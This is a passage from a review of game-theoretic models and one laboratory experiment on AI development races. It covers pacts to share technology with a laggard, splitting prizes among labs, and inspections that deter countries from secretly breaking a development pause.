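The model requires enmity, e, to be below 1, so every state prefers defeat to disaster. This excludes the starting point of the running example and any state that fears conquest more than a shared catastrophe. A losing state in either case would be more inclined to gamble than any laggard in the paper. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could make a dangerous race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead, but they think reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from using the riskiest technologies may be more effective.

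### A pact to share discoveries

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a laggard would leave the race in return for technology. In their model, two states do research that brings useful everyday advances and may at some point bring a breakthrough, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. Nobody knows in advance which discovery will be the breakthrough. Either state's research may also cause an accident that harms both.

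Under the pact, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays the same until the leader reaches the breakthrough, which it keeps for itself. If either state breaks the pact, both stop cooperating for good. The laggard gives up its chance of winning in exchange for a steady supply of tested technology, without paying for research. The leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents, though it gives up some of its lead.

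In the main worked example, a state that does research pays 1 per period and makes a discovery 40% of the time. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. In every period after the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4. The gap is how many discoveries ahead the leader is.

| Gap | Does the laggard keep the pact? | Does the leader keep the pact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes |
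| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No |

The pact holds only at a gap of 2. The laggard would rather try to win if the gap is smaller, and the leader is confident enough of winning to stop sharing if it is larger. With other numbers, the pact can hold over a wider range of gaps. If everyday advances are worth little, that range has no upper limit, because a laggard far enough behind leaves the race with or without a pact. If they are worth a lot, both states race at any gap.

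Making defeat less harmful can destroy the pact, because a leader that shares out of fear of losing then has less reason to share. When the loser's cost falls from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard would keep the pact at every gap, but the leader would not keep it at any, so the two states race.

This is a serious objection to reducing the stakes for everyone, but it is weaker against an offer to the laggard. The example makes defeat less damaging for both states. If defeat became less damaging only for the laggard, the leader would still have almost as much reason to avoid a race.

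Stafford and Trager also compare the pact with paying the laggard to stay out. Payment can fail because of the commitment problem, since the laggard learns nothing and the gap keeps growing. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to rejoin the race. Payment works better in some cases, but sharing works better when everyday discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is probably far off. For some parameter values, sharing works even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

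In this model, states choose whether to do research but not how carefully to do it. The pact reduces accidents because it leaves one state doing research instead of two. So the results show when a laggard might accept defeat in return for technology, but they don't show whether a laggard that stayed in the race would drop its safety work.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why competing laboratories go too fast. First, arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Second, each laboratory considers only part of the danger its speed creates, because the others bear the rest. In the model, three equal laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the gains of all three.

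Gan assumes that the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and adjusts the contest so that the laboratories spend half their computing power on this research. A common rule, chosen to maximise their joint gains, would reduce the chance to 6%. If speed did not affect who won the prize, the chance would fall to 12% without any rule, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

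If the prize does not depend on speed, each laboratory gets a third of it on average, the same as if the three split it equally. The same model can therefore show the effect of partial sharing. Splitting half of the prize halves the reward for speed, so the second row below follows from Gan's calculation for a smaller prize.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to the final level of AI | Chance of catastrophe |
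|---|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps the whole prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Laboratories split half of the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Laboratories split the whole prize | 0.3% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest matters less if the race is less dangerous to begin with. When racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and removing the contest first closes 69% of that gap. If the laboratories first take full account of the danger they create, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap in the 75% case and 20% in the 25% case. Averaging the results from the two orders gives 65% and 44%.

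Gan's percentages depend on illustrative assumptions and are not estimates for real companies. They suggest that sharing a prize could remove much of the danger even if nobody limited the speed of research. However, Gan's three laboratories are equally advanced, so none of them is desperate.

### Two countries and a secret breakout

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about countries, studies a leader and a follower that agree to pause development but can each secretly resume it. In the numerical example, survival is worth 1 to a country and strategic control is worth another 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

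Two countries that both pause each get a payoff of 2.5, compared with 1.0 each if they race. But a country that advances while its rival stays paused gets 3.2 and leaves the rival with 0.6. Inspections can make the pause hold, because a country caught in time gets only 1.0 once its rival restarts and they race. Secretly advancing stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%.

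The leader's head start gives it time to respond to a breakout. In the example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, because the follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after 24 months the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Inspectors then have to detect a breakout sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months of the pause the inspections would cost more than the agreement is worth. Even before that, the two countries might race because each expects the other to.

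Gan's game does not include sharing, but it is simple to add. Suppose a country that gains control always gives the other a share of what control is worth, unless there is a catastrophe.

| Share handed over | Advance alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.20 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 2.88 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 2.56 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 25% | 2.40 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

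Giving the loser 10% of the prize lowers the chance of detection needed to sustain the agreement from 32% to 20%, and the agreement could last beyond month 24. At 20%, a country that discovers its rival's breakout gets a higher payoff from waiting (1.24) than from restarting (1.00), so its threat to restart is no longer believable and the rival can gain a little by advancing. Above about 22%, both countries prefer to pause whatever the other does, and the agreement needs no inspectors.

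The middle range is still better than a race, because only one country advances and the chance of catastrophe is 20% instead of 40%. But it shows that a generous promise can weaken a threat that was sustaining an agreement. The prize here is also mostly strategic control, so handing over a fifth of it would mean sharing power.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms may restrain themselves without any agreement. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, the leader slows down in its own interest. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Hiding progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

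Even in the restrained outcome, a firm that has fallen behind races at full speed until it catches up. This does no harm in the model, because only the most advanced firm creates risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a desperate state that had fallen behind would be dangerous only once it caught up, and paying it to slow down earlier would achieve little. In a related model from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe each other well, each waits for the other to stop first.

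### What people do when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simple two-player race. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

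Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

The clearest pattern in the unplanned analyses was that players copied their opponents. In the main specifications, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Falling behind was also associated with unsafe choices. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step a player was behind.

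The second pattern is barely significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounts for each player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that does not. The estimates also point the other way for players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, as these players were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The paper's title therefore claims more than the results support.

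A player's position is also hard to interpret. Unsafe choices always moved players further, so players who were behind had made fewer of them than their opponents. If they later made unsafe choices, they might have feared losing, been irritated with the opponent, or realized late that unsafe choices were faster. An experiment that assigned head starts at random could separate these explanations.

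The prize structure was the same for everyone, so the experiment did not test whether sharing the prize makes people more careful. Other tournament experiments come closer to testing this. Reviewing them, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risks when their chance of winning is low and when more of the reward goes to the winner. These effects vary with the rules of the contest and with how people did in earlier rounds.

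Those findings are encouraging for prize-sharing, but risk-taking in laboratory tournaments does not normally endanger everybody else. A more relevant experiment would include a shared disaster, vary what the loser receives, and let some losers keep their payment even if they caused the disaster. It would show whether people respond to the unconditional floor as the running example predicts.

### Applying the results to states

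The models disagree about the effect of the gap because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the leader's can, so a distant laggard makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe assume that either state's can, so a distant laggard can be the greater danger if its inferior technology might still win. Which assumption fits AI better depends on whether a system built by the country in second place could cause a global disaster by itself. If it could, the laggard's desperation matters even while it is well behind.

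In most of these models, no one has to trust the winner to share the benefits. The windfall clause and Gan's equal split, for example, both assume that someone enforces the division of the prize. They are therefore more useful for estimating what a reliable promise would achieve than for judging whether a state could make one. *The IAEA Solution* is the main exception, because the leader keeps sharing only while that is in its interest. It is also one of the few models built for states, along with *Safety Not Guaranteed* and Gan's paper on agreements.

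All of the models also treat each racer as a single decision-maker. Suppose a country's people would be fairly content with second place (an enmity of 0.2), but its ruler expects to lose everything (an enmity of 1). In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, a leading racer with a lead of 0.2 could be completely safe if the people decided, but the chance of disaster is 80% if the ruler decides.
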